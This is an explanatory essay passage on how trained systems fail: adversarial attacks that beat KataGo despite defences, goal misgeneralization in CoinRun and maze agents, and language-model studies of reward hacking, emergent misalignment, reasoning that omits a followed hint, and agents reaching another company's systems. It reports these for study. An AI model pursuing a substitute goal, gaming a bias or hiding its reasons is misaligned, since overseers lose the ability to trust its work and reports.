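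Hobbyists and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before. People who use the program to analyse ordinary games may never encounter them. A forecast based on KataGo's average results would have worked for those users but been badly wrong for anyone relying on KataGo against an opponent looking for a weakness.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

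In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from positions with such rings. This worked against the original attacker, which by May 2023 won none of 50 games against a version of KataGo limited to 32 simulations a move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved program, and the attacker started winning again.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. The table includes Wang's result from May 2023.

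| Defence | Attack | Defender's simulations per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on rings, May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| The same, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| The same, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Long ring | 512 | 81% |
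| Transformer network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones as if it could capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. According to the developer's comment on *Beyond the Board*, the same shape turns up fairly often in ordinary games, where that rule makes no difference. Although the program receives the rule as an input, the network's predictions for these positions stay the same whichever version of the rule is in force. It seems to have learned from a great many games to ignore the rule.

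Over nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues alternately trained a Go-playing attacker against the current defender and a defender against the latest attacker. The final defender lost only a few per cent of its games to the attackers it had trained against. Two new attackers still beat it regularly, although their rings of stones look much like the earlier ones to a human. An amateur who understands why one ring is dangerous can handle the next, but the network had apparently learned a defence too narrow to cover the new rings.

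Tseng and colleagues trained a strong Go program with a transformer, and it misjudged large rings just as KataGo and its rivals had. Those programs used convolutional networks, which analyse the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, but this does not seem to explain the weakness if a transformer shares it. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play, in which a program meets only opponents that share its blind spots.

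The defences did help. The attacker that won 81 per cent of games at 512 simulations won only 4 per cent at 4,096. Defending against a known attack also took little computing, whereas finding new attacks took 18 times as much. Tseng and colleagues think that enough varied attacks might eventually make a Go program secure. KataGo's main training run began moving to transformers in August 2026, and the project's updates describe them as stronger and more efficient than earlier networks. The updates don't mention ring attacks, and Tseng's result is a good reason not to assume the new design has removed the problem.

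### The coin at the end of the level

KataGo was still trying to win, in the sense that its training rewarded winning, but it misjudged the position. In a second kind of failure, a system keeps its skill but uses it to pursue a goal its designers did not intend.

The standard example uses CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to test how agents perform on levels they have not seen. A program can generate any number of levels, and in each one the character starts at the far left and the coin lies at the far right.

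In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used PPO to train agents on 100,000 of these levels for 200 million steps. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. The agents learned to finish the levels reliably. The researchers then moved the coin to a random reachable place and tested the agents without further training. The agents still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but generally ignored the coin.

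An agent that ignores the coin will still pick it up fairly often, because the coin may lie in its path. *CoinRun* (2023) repeats the experiment and reports that the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for the paper's baseline agent. The difference may come only from the trained agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava, since it kept running to the right after passing a coin.

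The agent could have been following either of two strategies, running right or heading for the wall that marks the end of each level. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the character pass through the wall, and in all 114 cases where an agent reached it, the agent carried on to the right. PPO, like Dreamer, also trains a critic, whose estimates of future reward were highest near the wall, whether or not a coin was there. The policy network and the critic had thus learned different substitutes for the coin, although they had trained together on the same reward.

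The researchers then trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the training levels. Doing this in just 2 per cent of levels greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further. The training score would have revealed little of this difference, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose two agents finish every level, but one always gets the coin while the other always runs right and hits a misplaced coin half the time. The first would average 10 points, and the second would average 9.9 if 2 per cent of coins were misplaced and 10 if none were.

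*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a similar result with a different change. When the training coins lay anywhere in the last fifth of the level, the agent learned to find coins anywhere in the level, including places where it had never encountered one.

### Incompetence and the wrong goal

Langosco and colleagues call the CoinRun result goal misgeneralization, and distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the agent gets stuck, dies or acts at random. To make the distinction exact, they compare two explanations of a path τ that the agent has taken:

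$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

On the left, *R* ranges over possible goals, and *p*(τ | *R*) is the chance that something pursuing *R* would take path τ. On the right, *d* ranges over "devices", fixed sets of reactions that pursue nothing, such as "turn left at a wall". The weights η measure how plausible each goal or device is beforehand. An agent has misgeneralized its goal if its reward in the new setting is low and, on average, *p*<sub>agt</sub> is greater than *p*<sub>dev</sub>. This means that a goal explains its behaviour better than fixed reactions do, but the goal is the wrong one.

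The definition was checked on constructed paths through a 20-by-20 grid. The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better explanation.

| Path | Pursuing a goal | Fixed reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 |
| Wanders after the starting point has moved | 72 | 69 |
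| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 |

In the second row, the gap of 15.9 means that a goal explains the path about 8 million times better than fixed reactions do. In the third row, fixed reactions explain it about 20 times better. The test works on a grid because there are few possible goals to add up. Nobody can do the sum for a large environment, so people have to judge an agent's goal by changing the setting and watching what the agent does, as Langosco and colleagues did with the wall.

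When skills transfer better to new settings, an agent with the right goal fails less often, but an agent with the wrong goal reaches the wrong outcome more often. Suppose a company trains an agent to order from the best supplier, which happens to come first in every training list, and the agent learns to order from whichever supplier is first. When a new list puts a different supplier first, an agent that can complete 10 per cent of orders sends about 10 in every 100 to the wrong supplier. One that can complete 95 per cent sends about 95, and each order looks like competent work.

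The harm depends on what the agent can do and what it pursues. In CoinRun the agent only misses coins, but Langosco and colleagues argue that a capable agent with a wrong goal could cause arbitrarily bad outcomes, while incompetence causes only accidents. Agents can now act outside games. OpenAI later reported that in July 2026 agents it was testing reached another company's real systems.

### Whether broader training closes the gap

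A natural reply is that these systems trained on too narrow a range of situations. If making 2 per cent of training levels unusual can largely correct the goal in CoinRun, a system trained on a wide enough range should rarely meet a situation where the intended goal and a substitute lead to different behaviour.

The CoinRun results support this, but they also show that the kind of breadth matters. The 100,000 original levels varied greatly in layout, which taught the agents to run and jump well in new levels. But the coin was always at the end of the level, so the agents had no training examples that distinguished getting the coin from reaching the end. The researchers could fix this easily because they already knew they needed to vary the coin's position.

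A little variety in training isn't always enough to teach the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and it later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. When they scattered the cheese over a region around the corner, the mouse did better, but it kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. In another maze, agents learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. In training, the goal had always been both yellow and a line, so the designers could not have learned from the reward whether the agents would follow colour or shape.

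An agent can also learn a substitute for the intended goal even when the two sometimes differ during training. In one game, agents earned reward by opening chests with keys. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting keys was nearly always worthwhile. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Some even tried to reach the pictures of the keys they were already carrying.

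Designers who don't know which coincidence matters can let a program look for it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies methods that choose training levels by regret, the gap between the best possible reward in a level and the reward the agent gets:

$$\text{regret}(\pi, \ell) = V^{*}_{\ell} - V^{\pi}_{\ell}$$

Here π is the agent's policy, ℓ is a level, *V*\* is the best possible expected reward and *V*<sup>π</sup> is the agent's. Suppose the agent always runs right. In a level with the coin on a side path, the best possible reward is 10 and the agent gets 0, so the regret is 10 and the program selects the level for more practice. In a level where nobody can reach the coin, both rewards are 0, so the regret is 0. A program that picked the levels with the lowest scores might choose the impossible level, from which the agent can't learn anything.

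The paper finds that choosing levels by regret reduces goal misgeneralization, so breadth can help even when people have not identified the problem in advance. But the program can only select levels its generator can produce. If the generator always puts the coin at the end, no level will expose the problem. These experiments also used reinforcement learning agents in small environments, at a much smaller scale than current language models.

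Language models are a harder test of the reply because their training is much broader. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes something close to a text version of CoinRun, in which a language model is trained further on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer is always option A. The answer key contains no errors, but despite its broad earlier training, the model learns to choose by position, and its behaviour also changes on data outside the field of those questions.

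Additional training on one narrow subject, such as harmful advice, can make a language model behave badly across many others, according to research summarised in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026). Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The same paper cites work from 2023 which found that even additional training on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training.

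These studies count against the strong form of the reply, that early broad training protects a model from later narrow training. They don't refute the weaker form, that breadth helps when it covers the relevant differences. Shuffling the answer options would presumably remove most of the position effect, as moving the coin did in CoinRun. The researchers also built the bias in deliberately, so the results are weak evidence of how often ordinary training produces something similar. A better test would be to train copies of one model further, each with more variety than the last, and measure how they behave in settings that none of them had practised.

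People can read a language model's reasoning, which gives them a source of evidence they lacked with the CoinRun agent. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* cites a 2026 experiment by Young, who gave reasoning models misleading hints. In 55.4 per cent of the cases where a model followed the hint, its private reasoning mentioned the hint but its answer did not, so a person who read only the answer would have missed the reason for the choice. In 0.5 per cent, only the answer mentioned the hint. In the remaining 44 per cent, either both mentioned it or neither did, so people can't rely on the reasoning to reveal every substitute a model has learned.
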